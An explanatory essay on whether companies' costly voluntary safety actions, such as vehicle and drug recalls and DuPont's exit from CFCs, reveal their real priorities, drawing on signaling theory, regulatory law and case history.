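# Costly voluntary safety actions in hazardous industries, and whether they predicted later conduct

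## What counts as a costly voluntary safety action

Companies that make dangerous products sometimes spend heavily on safety before any law requires it. In 1988 DuPont, the American chemical manufacturer, announced that it would give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), profitable refrigerants and propellants that destroy the ozone layer. During the same decade it kept quiet about what it was learning about PFOA, a persistent chemical it used to make Teflon. Someone who knew only about the CFC decision might reasonably have concluded that DuPont put safety ahead of sales. Regulators, investors and the public often have little besides such visible sacrifices to judge a company by, so it matters whether these sacrifices are reliable evidence of its priorities. Outsiders now face the same problem when artificial intelligence developers delay or withhold products.

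A costly voluntary safety action is a step that reduces a hazard, costs the company money or sales, and goes beyond what the law requires at the time. If a factory installs a filter five years before a rule requires one, the action still counts as voluntary after the rule takes effect. Installing a filter because a permit requires it is compliance, however expensive the filter is.

In *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures*, the political scientist Aseem Prakash similarly defines voluntary programmes as policies that firms adopt without being legally required to. He does not require them to be costly, however, and some of his examples more than paid for themselves. Green Lights, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme, gave companies technical advice on efficient lighting, and many of them saved enough on energy to earn a return of around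 50 percent on their spending.

Cost therefore needs two measures. Gross cost is what the company spends or forgoes on the action. Net cost is gross cost minus what the company could expect to gain or avoid by acting. Suppose a manufacturer drops a solvent that earns it $50 million a year. That is the gross cost, and probably the figure the company will publicize. If the company expects to earn $35 million a year from a substitute and avoid $10 million a year in lawsuits, the net cost is $5 million a year. If a ban is due in two years anyway, the net cost lasts only two years.

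Prakash lists several gains that can offset the cost of voluntary action. A company may win customers who want cleaner products, and it may forestall a regulation or shape its terms. If a voluntary standard later becomes law, a technologically advanced company will also have raised its rivals' cost of entry. The company may also improve its reputation, which Prakash thinks is often the main motive. That gain is hard to quantify, and part of it can go to competitors who did nothing, since the public tends to judge an industry as a whole. He also allows that some managers act because they think it right. An outsider can therefore know roughly what an action cost before these gains and still be unsure whether its net cost was large, small or negative.

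Later conduct also falls into two kinds. Same-hazard conduct is what the company went on to do about the danger the action addressed, and other-hazard conduct is what it did, then or later, about its other dangers. If a carmaker recalls a model because the airbag can rupture, same-hazard conduct includes whether it has replacement airbags ready and whether it gets the cars repaired. Whether it conceals a fault in the ignition switch is other-hazard conduct.

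Even on the same hazard, a company's repairs can lag well behind its announcement. The *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), from the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025. Manufacturers had a final remedy available within two months for 79 percent of these recalls, but those accounted for only 53 percent of the recalled vehicles. For 41 recalls, affecting about six million vehicles, the remedy took more than a year. The average completion rate was 61.5 percent for recalls begun in 2021 and 73.4 percent for those begun in 2024. Some of the shortfall comes from owners who ignore the recall letter, but NHTSA has found that completion also varies with the manufacturer and with how long owners wait for a remedy.

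### What "voluntary" means in law

The condition that no law required the action is probably the hardest part of the definition to apply, because American law uses the word "voluntary" for actions that companies take under very different amounts of pressure.

Drug recalls are the clearest case of an action that is legally voluntary but often taken under pressure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a drug recall as a voluntary action by the company, but notes that the company may be acting at the agency's request. Recalls were voluntary because FDA lacked the power to order them. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* (2010) states that the agency had no authority to mandate a recall of a human drug, but could seize the product or seek an injunction. It also acknowledges that manufacturers typically recall defective batches to avoid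 worse consequences. According to FDA Law Blog's *Who can Recall what FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority is?*, FDA told the court in a patent case involving the drug maker Hospira that it had no mechanism to enforce a request for a recall. This is consistent with the 2010 document, since FDA could still go to court against a company that kept selling the drug.

So the formal label on a drug recall is almost no guide to how free the company was. That freedom also depends on the type of product. FDA's *CDER 2007 Update* noted that the agency already had statutory power to recall medical devices and biologics (products such as vaccines and blood), but not drugs. In October 2018, Congress made an exception for controlled substances (drugs such as opioids whose handling the law restricts). Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, if FDA finds a reasonable probability that such a drug would cause death or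 serious harm, it may order companies to stop distributing it, must offer them an informal hearing within ten days, and may then amend the order to require a recall. A manufacturer withdrawing a contaminated opioid therefore faces a possible recall order, unlike one withdrawing a contaminated blood-pressure tablet.

Legislators have tried repeatedly to close the gap. Congress was considering bills to give FDA the power over drugs in general when the Pink Sheet (2010), a trade publication, covered the agency's guidance. Another bill, the *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, reached the House of Representatives in March 2026 and would largely close the gap by replacing "controlled substance" with "drug" in the existing law. A company that recalled a drug while such a bill was pending may have been influenced by the bill, since a conspicuous refusal would have helped its sponsors.

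For cars the regulator does have the power to force a recall, and its records separate "uninfluenced" recalls from "influenced" ones. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet gives the distinction in plainer terms: of the 628 vehicle recalls of 2013, manufacturers initiated 462 and NHTSA urged 166. (NHTSA's own table has 461 and 167.) Over the years 2005 to 2025, counting tyres, child seats and other equipment along with vehicles, the picture depends a good deal on what one counts:

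| US safety recalls, from NHTSA's figures | Uninfluenced | Influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls, 2005–2025 | 14,630 | 2,301 |
| Units recalled, 2005–2025 | 408.7 million | 323.6 million |
| Recalls, 2025 | 874 | 123 |
| Units recalled, 2025 | 15.5 million | 15.8 million |

Manufacturers conducted 86 percent of recalls without the regulator's influence, but those recalls covered only 56 percent of recalled units because the average influenced recall was about five times as large. Manufacturers may recall readily when it is cheap and resist when it is expensive, or NHTSA, with limited staff, may pursue the biggest problems. The totals are consistent with either explanation, and they do not support treating the high count of uninfluenced recalls as evidence that companies voluntarily accept high costs for safety.

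An uninfluenced recall is not fully voluntary either. Once a manufacturer determines that its product has a safety defect, the law requires it to file a report, notify owners within 60 days and provide a remedy. Its discretion lies mostly in how hard it looks for a defect and how soon it concludes that there is one. The regulator can influence these choices too. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024), who study NHTSA's investigations, describe an agency that has to weigh the danger of leaving unsafe cars on the road against the danger of pressuring a manufacturer into a premature recall. In the case of the tyre maker Firestone, the agency determined that some Wilderness tyres were defective more than a year after the company's first recall of certain tyres. Less than two weeks later, Firestone announced a recall rather than contest the finding, as Safety Research & Strategies recounts in *What Do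 the Takata Recalls Really Mean?* Although Firestone announced this recall itself, it would be a mistake to count it with recalls that nobody had asked for.

In the chemical industry, disclosures that look voluntary are often compulsory. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, in force since 1 January 1977, covers companies that make, import, process or distribute chemicals. According to EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*, a company that obtains information which "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment must inform the agency immediately, unless it knows the agency already has the information. In its current guidance, EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 days in most cases. The managers responsible for a company's reporting can face personal civil or criminal liability. A company that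 sends EPA an alarming study has therefore usually done only what the law requires.

EPA accepts voluntary notices, which it labels "For Your Information", from people who have no duty to report and from companies unsure whether their evidence meets the threshold for mandatory reporting. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request* estimates five voluntary submissions a year, compared with 552 mandatory ones. The same document describes a 1991 audit programme in which "voluntary" meant something close to coming forward before being caught. Companies chose whether to join, and the programme ended in settlements with 123 companies over their compliance with a duty that was already 14 years old.

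Companies still make some voluntary choices before and after they report. Section 8(e) does not require testing, so a company that tests for harm takes on a reporting duty that a competitor avoids by not testing. EPA says nearly all the notices come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity testing. Many companies have told the agency that after reporting they warned workers and customers, changed their processes, or stopped production temporarily or permanently. These later steps come closer to the definition than the report does, although a company that takes them knows the regulator already has the evidence.

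### Five questions to put to each case

The same visible act is open to several readings. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, in *Product Recall*, a review of marketing research, note that scholars have treated a recall as a sign of poor quality, as an act of social responsibility, as the disclosure of bad news, as the result of short-sighted management, and as evidence that a company is learning from its mistakes or failing to. Pressure from outside does not sort these out, because managers who feel threatened might recall more products, to be safe, or fewer, to avoid looking incompetent. To get further, one has to ask the same things of every case:

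1. Did the law require the action, or was it about to?
2. What did the action cost, gross and net, as things looked at the time?
3. What did the company then do about the same hazard?
4. What did it do about its other hazards?
5. Were the same people in charge?

The words "as things looked at the time" mean that we judge an action's cost by what the company expected, without hindsight, because the expectation bears on its motive. A company may give up a product expecting a heavy loss and then, by luck, make a fortune on the replacement, while another may expect to profit and lose money. The evidence for what a company expected is in its internal forecasts and in what regulators and competitors were saying that year. Share prices are less helpful. Astvansh and colleagues cite studies in which the stock market's response to recalls ranged from a fall of 17.36 percent to a rise of 6.06 percent.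 But a fall on the day of a recall reflects both the cost of recalling and the news that the product was defective, and the company would have borne some of the loss from the defect even without a recall.

The question about people is there because a company can keep its name for a century while everyone who runs it changes. Suppose a chief executive orders an expensive product withdrawal and retires, and fifteen years later a different management hides a different danger. The concealment is little evidence about the first executive's sincerity, but it helps show how long outsiders could safely have relied on the withdrawal as a guide to the company, which is more useful for most of them to know. The same problem arises within a single year in a large company, because the division that gives up one product may have nothing to do with the division that defends another.

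### Famous cases and other kinds of evidence

The best-known examples are a poor sample for answering these questions in general. People remember a company's costly gesture either because business schools teach it as a model or because a later scandal made it ironic. Few people have reason to write about a company that made a sacrifice and then behaved decently for thirty years.

Famous cases can mislead readers about whether costly safety actions predict good conduct. Suppose 100 of 200 companies took such an action. Ten of them later caused a scandal, compared with 20 of the 100 that did not act. Scandal was half as common among the companies that acted, so the action was a good sign. Now suppose authors wrote about eight of the ten companies that acted and later caused a scandal, but only five of the 90 that acted and did not. A reader would find 13 famous cases, eight of which ended badly,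 and conclude that costly safety actions are a warning sign. If authors instead preferred inspiring stories and ended each one at the action, the reader would make the opposite error. We cannot tell from the famous cases which bias is stronger. They also leave out the companies that never acted, which we need for comparison.

Histories of single companies remain worth having for what they contain in detail. Court documents and internal memoranda can show what managers knew, what they expected an action to cost, and who took the decision, which no large dataset records. (Litigation also produces most such papers, so the companies with the fullest records tend to be the ones that somebody sued.)

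Statistical studies include ordinary companies. Prakash recommends judging a voluntary measure by comparing adopters with non-adopters, and adopters before and after they adopt it. Because companies choose whether to take part, each comparison has a weakness that the other only partly corrects. When EPA invited nearly 10,000 facilities to join a pollution-reduction programme called 33/50, about 1,300 agreed, and they may well have been cleaner, richer or more closely watched from the start. This self-selection rules out the claim that the action made a company careful, but if careful companies are the ones that volunteer, volunteering still helps predict conduct even when it changes nothing. Coverage is also uneven. Astvansh and colleagues report that marketing research on recalls concentrates on cars, food and consumer goods in the United States, has little on drugs, and has produced no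 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate results).

Experiments remove self-selection by randomly assigning people to do a good deed or not, then observing what they do next. They can therefore test whether one good act causes or discourages another, which is hard to do with company records. But their evidence on companies is less direct, because the participants are individuals making small choices rather than boards deciding what happens to a product line.

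Economic theory helps identify which actions could tell an outsider something about a company's commitment to safety, though it supplies no cases. If an action would be just as profitable for a careless company as for a careful one, it doesn't help an outsider tell them apart, however large the announced sum. Economists use the term "signal" for an observable action from which others infer something hidden, and they have worked out in some detail when a signal's cost makes it believable.

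## Economic theory: when cost reveals a firm's intentions

The standard model of costly signals concerns job applicants. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but can see how much education the applicant has. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when education would indicate productivity even if it taught nothing useful. He concluded that it would do so only if it cost productive people less than unproductive people, counting time and effort as well as money. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice.

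In his example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The education needed for the higher wage costs a less productive worker 1.5, which is more than the extra 1 she would earn, so she doesn't get it. It costs a more productive worker only 0.75, so he does. The employer finds that the educated workers are more productive and keeps the pay scale. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has this result, whereas everyone would get the education if the threshold were below 1 and nobody would if it were above 2.

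The same reasoning applies to safety if we replace productivity with carefulness, meaning how much profit a company will give up to reduce a danger. Let B be what a company gains when outsiders believe it careful rather than careless, for example through loyal customers or less suspicious regulators. Let c₁ be what the action costs a careful company and c₂ what it costs a careless one, after subtracting side benefits such as sales of a substitute but before counting B. The action separates the two kinds of company only if

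c₁ < B < c₂

Suppose withdrawing a product would cost any company $50 million in profit, and B, the reward for seeming careful, is $40 million. A careless company keeps selling. A careful company would have paid $30 million to prevent the injuries, so its net cost is only $20 million, and it withdraws the product. Now suppose a different withdrawal costs $100 million in profit and B is $120 million. The net cost is $70 million for the careful company and $100 million for the careless one, so both withdraw the product. The lost profit is twice as large as before, but outsiders can't tell from the withdrawal which kind of company they are looking at. However large the cost, a withdrawal reveals that a company is careful only if it would cost a careless company more than it costs a careful one, and more than the reward for seeming careful.

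A believable action therefore need not be a loss for the company that takes it. The careful company in the $50 million case comes out ahead once we count its reputation and the value it places on preventing injuries. The withdrawal is informative because a careless company would have lost by copying it.

Practical differences between firms can also make an action harder for careless ones. A company with old equipment and poor records has more to fix before it can invite inspectors in. Minor and Morgan (2011), in *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, make a similar point about corporate social responsibility (CSR). Bad managers can easily imitate and publicize charitable giving, but to avoid buying from an abusive supplier, they would have to investigate its labour practices, find an alternative and stay vigilant afterwards.

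In Spence's model, education can fail as a signal even when it costs less productive workers more. If education is very useful in itself, everyone invests heavily in it, and it no longer distinguishes productive workers from others. Joining Green Lights, the efficient-lighting programme, is weak evidence of environmental concern for the same reason. Everyone may also invest in education only because employers assume that anyone who does not is unproductive. Similarly, every company in an industry might keep a safety certificate because lacking one would look bad, even though the certificate reveals nothing about any of them.

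Signaling can also fail when the signal comes only in large lumps. If workers could buy only one unit of education or three, one unit would be too cheap to deter the less productive workers, and three would cost the more productive workers 1.5 for a gain of 1. Companies often face similar choices, since they either sell a product or withdraw it. A careful company may have no action that is expensive enough to be convincing and cheap enough to be worth taking, in which case its inaction is only weak evidence that it is careless.

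The analogy with hiring is weakest on feedback. In Spence's model, employers learn how productive people are after hiring them, and correct any mistaken beliefs before the next round of hiring. Outsiders may wait decades to learn whether a company handled a slow-acting poison carefully, and may never learn, so they can trust an uninformative signal for much longer than an employer could.

### How far an action should change an observer's mind

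A costly action seldom separates careful companies from careless ones perfectly, so an observer has to judge how much to revise an opinion of a company that takes it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies are careful, and that a careful company takes the action with probability 0.8 and a careless one with probability 0.2. Then 240 careful companies and 140 careless ones take it, so about 63 percent of the companies that act are careful. An observer who sees a company act should therefore raise the probability that it is careful from 30 percent to about 63 percent.

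Suppose the action pays for itself in some other way, so that careless companies take it with probability 0.7. The same 240 careful companies still take it, but so do 490 careless ones. Only 240 of the 730 companies that take it are careful, or about 33 percent, so the observer has learned almost nothing.

The two cases differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the action is from a careful company than from a careless one. The ratio is 4 in the first calculation and about 1.14 in the second. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so odds of 3 to 7 become 12 to 7 in the first case and 24 to 49 in the second. The amount the company spent affects the result only if it changes how probable the action is from each kind of company.

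Declining to act is also evidence. When the action is unprofitable for careless companies, 60 careful and 560 careless companies decline, so the estimated probability that a declining company is careful falls to about 10 percent. When the action is profitable even for careless companies, 60 careful and 210 careless companies decline, and the probability falls to about 22 percent. In the second case, an observer learns more from a refusal than from an action.

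Critics can draw too strong a conclusion when they discover that a company profited from a safety action. In the calculation, this discovery weakens the evidence that the company is careful, but the estimated probability still ends at 33 percent, slightly above where it started. An action counts against a company only if careless companies are more likely than careful ones to take it.

Economists have modelled several reasons why a careless company might take a costly safety action, and each implies something different about what the company will do next.

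### Acting to forestall regulation

A company may clean up voluntarily because it expects the government to demand more if it does nothing. A technical director of the American home appliance makers' association once argued that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government." *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) opens with this quotation and models the motive in three stages. First, companies choose how much pollution to cut. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to organize and lobby for a stricter rule, which the companies would lobby against. Finally, the companies produce and sell under whatever rule results.

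The companies can head off a rule because campaigning for it costs consumers money. Suppose consumers could win a rule worth $100 million to them by spending $30 million on a campaign. They would be $70 million better off, so the companies offer a voluntary cut worth slightly more than $70 million, which is just enough to keep them from campaigning. In the full model, the voluntary cut also affects what a campaign would achieve.

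If organizing is so expensive that consumers would never campaign for regulation, companies make no voluntary cuts. As organizing becomes cheaper, companies have to offer larger cuts. If it becomes very cheap, satisfying consumers may cost companies more than fighting them, and voluntary cuts may disappear again. Companies also have trouble coordinating, because each would like the others to pay for preventing regulation. Without an agreement, they can prevent it in fewer circumstances.

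Maxwell and colleagues looked for evidence in releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40 percent in the United States between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required it. They used membership of conservation groups to measure how credible the threat of regulation was in each state, and corrected statistically for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. States with more members per head had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped, as we would expect if companies were responding to the threat. But these states probably also have more managers and customers who care about pollution, so the comparison cannot easily separate the effect of their concern from that of the threat of regulation.

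A company that acts for this reason should oppose stricter rules and do only as much about the hazard as the threat of regulation requires. The model assumes that the voluntary step is binding, for instance because it is built into the company's production technology. If the company can reverse the step cheaply, it should slacken once politicians lose interest. Its conduct on other hazards should depend on whether anyone is threatening to regulate those too.

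The action can still benefit the public. Under the conditions that Maxwell and colleagues examine, consumers do better with the voluntary cut than they would by campaigning for a rule, because they avoid the cost of the campaign. An observer can reasonably welcome such an action without inferring much from it about the company's character.

### Acting to invite regulation

Other companies want the stricter rule. A company can gain customers from regulation that raises its own costs a little and its competitors' costs a lot. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

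Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, explains how voluntary action could bring such a rule about. In the model, two companies make the same product with a dirty technology, and one can use a clean technology more cheaply than the other. The government wants to require the clean technology if it is affordable, but doesn't know whether it is, and by default leaves the industry alone. The government would ignore the efficient company if it merely announced that the technology was cheap, because that company would profit from regulation either way. So the company adopts the clean technology early. If doing so would be unprofitable with an expensive technology, the government can infer that the technology is cheap, and regulates.

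In one of his examples, if the technology is cheap, regulation raises the efficient company's profit by 56 percent and cuts its rival's by 75 percent. If the technology is expensive, adopting it early costs the efficient company 44 percent of its first-period profit, and regulation then raises its second-period profit by only 27 percent. Bluffing is therefore worthwhile only if the second period counts more than about 1.65 times as much as the first. In that case, the company may sometimes bluff, and the government may sometimes impose a rule that does more harm than good.

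Early adoption in this model is a costly signal that satisfies Spence's condition, and in the simplest case it is a perfectly reliable indicator of a company's compliance cost. But both companies care only about profit, so an outsider would be wrong to take early adoption as evidence that a company is careful.

Denicolò acknowledges that his conditions are restrictive, but he gives two cases that seem to fit them. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California's air regulator to base its new standard on that fuel. The industry's trade association strongly opposed the rules adopted in 1992, while Arco, the largest company in the market, supported them. The industry became more concentrated afterwards. In the other case, DuPont held patents on CFC substitutes when it began to lobby for tighter regulation of CFCs.

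A company with this motive should lobby for the rule, whereas a company trying to forestall regulation would resist it. The company with the technical advantage should also manage the same hazard well for as long as that advantage lasts, which could be a long time. We have no reason to expect it to take unusual care over hazards where it has no such advantage, and it may well oppose regulating them.

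The sequence of events alone doesn't show which motive a company had. Regulation often follows voluntary action, but the company may have tried to prevent the rule and failed, or succeeded in making it milder. Support for regulation is also ambiguous. A careful company might want a rule because its own withdrawal does little good if competitors take over the sales, but a company might also want a rule because it hurts competitors more. Support for a rule that hurts the company at least as much as its competitors would be better evidence of carefulness.

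### Good works as insurance

A company may also spend on good works to protect itself in case something goes wrong. *The Relationship Between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth* (Godfrey, 2005) argues that giving builds "moral capital" with the public, which protects shareholders when the company gets into trouble. Godfrey told BYU News that such a company could expect smaller fines, shorter boycotts and a quicker recovery in its share price (*Corporate philanthropy adds shareholder wealth says BYU study*).

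Minor and Morgan suggest that a company's earlier good works may protect it after an accident by leading investors and regulators to blame the accident more on bad luck and less on bad management. The spending is like an insurance premium, since it brings a return only after an accident. The type of good works seems to matter. In *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) found an insurance-like benefit from activities that serve society at large, but none from those directed at a company's trading partners.

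To test the idea on product recalls, Minor and Morgan took 184 recalls by large American companies between 1991 and 2006 and sorted the companies by their social responsibility ratings. They then measured how far each share price moved beyond what market conditions would explain:

| Company's rating before the recall | Recalls | Average abnormal share-price change |
|---|---|---|
| Does good, avoids harm | 19 | +1.10% |
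| Neither does good nor does harm | 55 | −0.50% |
| Does harm only | 83 | −0.90% |
| Does both good and harm | 27 | −2.51% |

They conclude that doing good protects a company that also avoids harm, and that investors punish a company that does good to compensate for harm. The pattern is suggestive, but the groups are small and the price changes vary widely. In the group that did both good and harm, the standard deviation was almost 9 percentage points, so an average over 27 recalls could easily be off by a point or two. The difference between that group and the companies that only did harm could be due to chance.

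Ordinary insurance gives two reasons for pessimism about later conduct. People who expect to make claims are keener to buy cover (adverse selection), and people who have cover may take less care (moral hazard). Either effect could make good works a sign of worse conduct to come. If 40 percent of careful companies and 60 percent of careless ones bought this kind of protection, our observer's estimate of the chance that a company is careful should fall from 30 percent to about 22 percent on seeing it buy.

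Luo, Kaul and Seo (2018), in *Winning us with trifles*, found such a pattern in the American oil industry, where donations softened the stock market's reaction to oil spills but companies that gave more also went on to spill more. According to the Carlson School of Management's *Carlson Faculty Show The Dark Side of Corporate Philanthropy Reputation Insurance*, each $100,000 in donations went with between $160,000 and $1.9 million in damage from further spills the next year. The connection was stronger in Republican-leaning states, which the researchers attribute to weaker public scrutiny of business. Their results fit both adverse selection and moral hazard. (Moral licensing, the idea that a good deed makes people feel freer to do a bad one, is a separate psychological hypothesis.)

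Generosity can also be a good sign. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2011) found that eBay sellers who tied more of their listings to charity received fewer customer complaints. The difference may be that eBay buyers soon discover whether a seller is honest, so a dishonest one gains little from looking generous. Oil spills are rare, so a careless company can benefit from a good reputation for years before one occurs.

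Both studies concern charity, which does not reduce the underlying hazard, whereas a costly safety action reduces the danger it addresses. If a company takes such an action as insurance, we should expect it to pick something visible, to keep it up while people are watching, and to be no more careful than other companies, or even less careful, about hazards the public has not noticed. Minor and Morgan advise managers to favour activities they can publicize to customers, investors and regulators. Expensive precautions that a company never publicized are therefore hard to explain as insurance, and are better evidence of carefulness than a well-publicized action that cost the same.

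### Other hazards and later managers

Even if an observer rules out all these motives and concludes that a company acted because it was careful, predicting what it will do next requires assuming that carefulness is a single trait shared across the whole company. Spence noted that education can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because the people who find it easy may be better at one kind of work but not at another. Similarly, a company may be careful about explosions, which visibly kill its own workers, but careless about a chemical that slowly contaminates a river.

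The loss of information can be large. Suppose the action that raised belief from 30 to 63 percent concerned explosions, and that half the companies that are careful about explosions are also careful about river pollution, compared with about 21 percent of the rest. Overall, 30 percent of companies are then careful about rivers. The same action raises the belief that the company is careful about rivers only from 30 to about 39 percent. If the two kinds of care were unrelated, the action would not change that belief.

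A company may also become less careful when its careful managers leave. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that new managers take over, and that they are no more likely to be careful than managers in general. A 63 percent belief that the company's managers are careful should then fall to about 42 percent after ten years and 34 percent after twenty. It would fall more slowly if careful managers choose careful successors, and faster if the owners removed the careful managers because the action was expensive.

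A company may continue to avoid the original hazard even after its managers are no longer concerned about it. Once the company has rebuilt a plant around a safer process, or closed the only factory that made a dangerous product, its next managers would have to spend money to bring the hazard back.

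## DuPont's exit from CFCs, 1974 to 1996

On 24 March 1988, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs, without setting a date. Although short accounts say it gave them up that year, it was still making them for American customers in 1995, the last year in which American law allowed it. About twenty years earlier, the company had first promised to stop if scientists showed that the chemicals were dangerous.

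### The pledge and the fight against regulation

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. No company had more at stake than DuPont. It owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, a study written with help from DuPont officials. (This is James Maxwell, not the economist of the same surname who modelled self-regulation.)

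In 1972, before anyone had accused it of causing a problem, DuPont invited other manufacturers to consider what happened to the nearly one billion pounds of fluorocarbons that escaped into the air each year. The resulting industry panel eventually paid for at least $20 million of research, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). DuPont would hardly have started this programme if it had preferred not to know the answer. Once Molina and Rowland had published, though, it also used the unfinished research as a reason to wait. It asked Congress and regulators for two or three more years, and one of its vice presidents told Congress in 1974 that the theory was "purely speculative", according to the advocacy magazine Multinational Monitor (1990).

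As part of this campaign, DuPont told Congress that it would stop production if credible data showed a threat to health. It repeated the promise in a New York Times advertisement in June 1975, saying that given "reputable evidence" of a health hazard, it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" (quoted in *Du Pont*, a critical Greenpeace paper). DuPont did not define reputable evidence, name anyone to judge it, or set a deadline for stopping. The promise required nothing of DuPont until the company itself decided the evidence was good enough, so a company with no intention of stopping could have made it just as easily. Smith (1998), who examined the ethics of DuPont's CFC strategy, argues that the pledge earned the company credibility and slowed the movement towards a ban.

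Johnson Wax, a large maker of household sprays, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFC propellants. Other companies followed, and in 1978 the United States banned most of the remaining aerosol uses. DuPont lost about a third of its CFC business, according to Smith, while European producers kept selling to aerosol makers because their governments had refused to adopt a similar ban. From then on, DuPont argued that any further controls should be international.

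In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted ozone depletion of 16 percent, EPA proposed extending controls to other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought producers together with the many small businesses that used the chemicals. *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* (Linden, 1993) quotes Senator John Chafee recalling "a parade of CFC users" who told him what new limits would do to their refrigeration businesses.

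Around the same time, DuPont stopped looking for substitutes. According to Smith, it spent $3 million to $4 million a year on them in the later 1970s and nothing in the early 1980s. Ronald Reagan, whose officials had little interest in regulating CFCs, had won the 1980 election, and the Academy cut its estimate of depletion to between 2 and 4 percent in reports of 1982 and 1983. Linden dates the halt to shortly after the election. If he is right, DuPont stopped before the Academy lowered its estimate, and the fading threat of regulation explains the decision better. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, gave the commercial reason that customers would not buy more expensive substitutes while CFCs were on sale.

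The lower estimates of depletion were reassuring only if CFC production stayed flat. DuPont's representatives repeatedly told scientists at meetings that the market was "mature", while world output was growing by roughly 7 percent a year. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had believed them, later accused the industry of lying. DuPont officials told Linden that they had not expected growth until 1986. If that is true, the world's largest producer still misjudged its own market for several years, and the error favored its interests.

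### The change of position in 1986

In 1985, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled the effect of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed and the director of the Alliance also believed by then that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. In a September 1986 position statement, DuPont supported an international limit on emissions but maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. The company explained that neither the market nor regulators had given anyone a reason to adopt substitutes, and estimated that with the right incentives it could introduce them in volume in about five years.

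Maxwell and Briscoe treat DuPont's decision to support a worldwide cap as the critical one, more so than its famous decision of 1988. Under a cap, customers would expect shortages and start to switch. The cap would also bind European producers, which the American aerosol ban had not done. DuPont still preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while EPA wanted one of 10. It supported the Montreal Protocol, the treaty of September 1987 that required CFC production to fall to half its 1986 level by 1998, partly because the likely alternative was a harsher American law.

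### March 1988

The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* traces the events that led to the announcement. On 22 February three senators challenged DuPont to honour its pledge. Heckert, by now chairman, replied on 4 March that the company stood by the pledge, but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions." On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that NASA had assembled, reported that ozone over the United States had fallen by 2.3 percent since 1969, with winter losses of up to 6.2 percent, figures given in the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning*. On 24 March Heckert wrote to the senators again, announcing "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs.

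Linden later wrote that DuPont had promised in 1988 to leave the CFC business by 2000. Neither that report nor the paper's fuller one, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, supports this. Officials gave no timetable beyond hoping to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years.

The announcement meets the definition of a voluntary action. No American law required an end to CFC production, and the treaty, which the Senate had just approved, required only a 50 percent cut. But stricter rules were clearly on the way. A bill to go beyond the treaty was already before Congress, and DuPont's officials recognized that the panel's findings would lead to earlier deadlines.

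### What leaving the business cost

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business. Smith puts their sales at $600 million a year, or 2 percent of the company's total. Their after-tax profit was 1.6 percent of sales in the later 1970s and 3 percent in the early 1980s. At 3 percent, $600 million in sales would yield a profit of $18 million a year. This only roughly measures the gross cost of leaving the business, because the margin is a few years older than the sales figure and the estimate omits the cost of closing or converting plants. DuPont wrote in 1992 that ceasing manufacture "would have no meaningful impact on our financial results."

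However, DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe report that it projected prices 5 to 10 times those of the two main CFCs. Most buyers could afford this, since the coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. DuPont also expected few competitors, because making the new chemicals took sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in capital. The whole industry had fewer than half a dozen major producers. The main obstacle was that nobody would pay the higher price while CFCs remained available, and regulation would remove that obstacle. This part of the story fits well with the economic model in which a company seeks rules that burden its rivals more than itself.

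Even at ten times the price of CFCs, the profit on the substitutes would depend on what they cost to make. Andersen and colleagues mention that an expert team convened by EPA in 1987 expected them to cost three to five times as much as CFCs to produce. If the substitutes cost five times as much to make and sold for five times as much, their profit margin would be the same as that of CFCs. If they cost three times as much to make and sold for ten times as much, most of the price would be profit.

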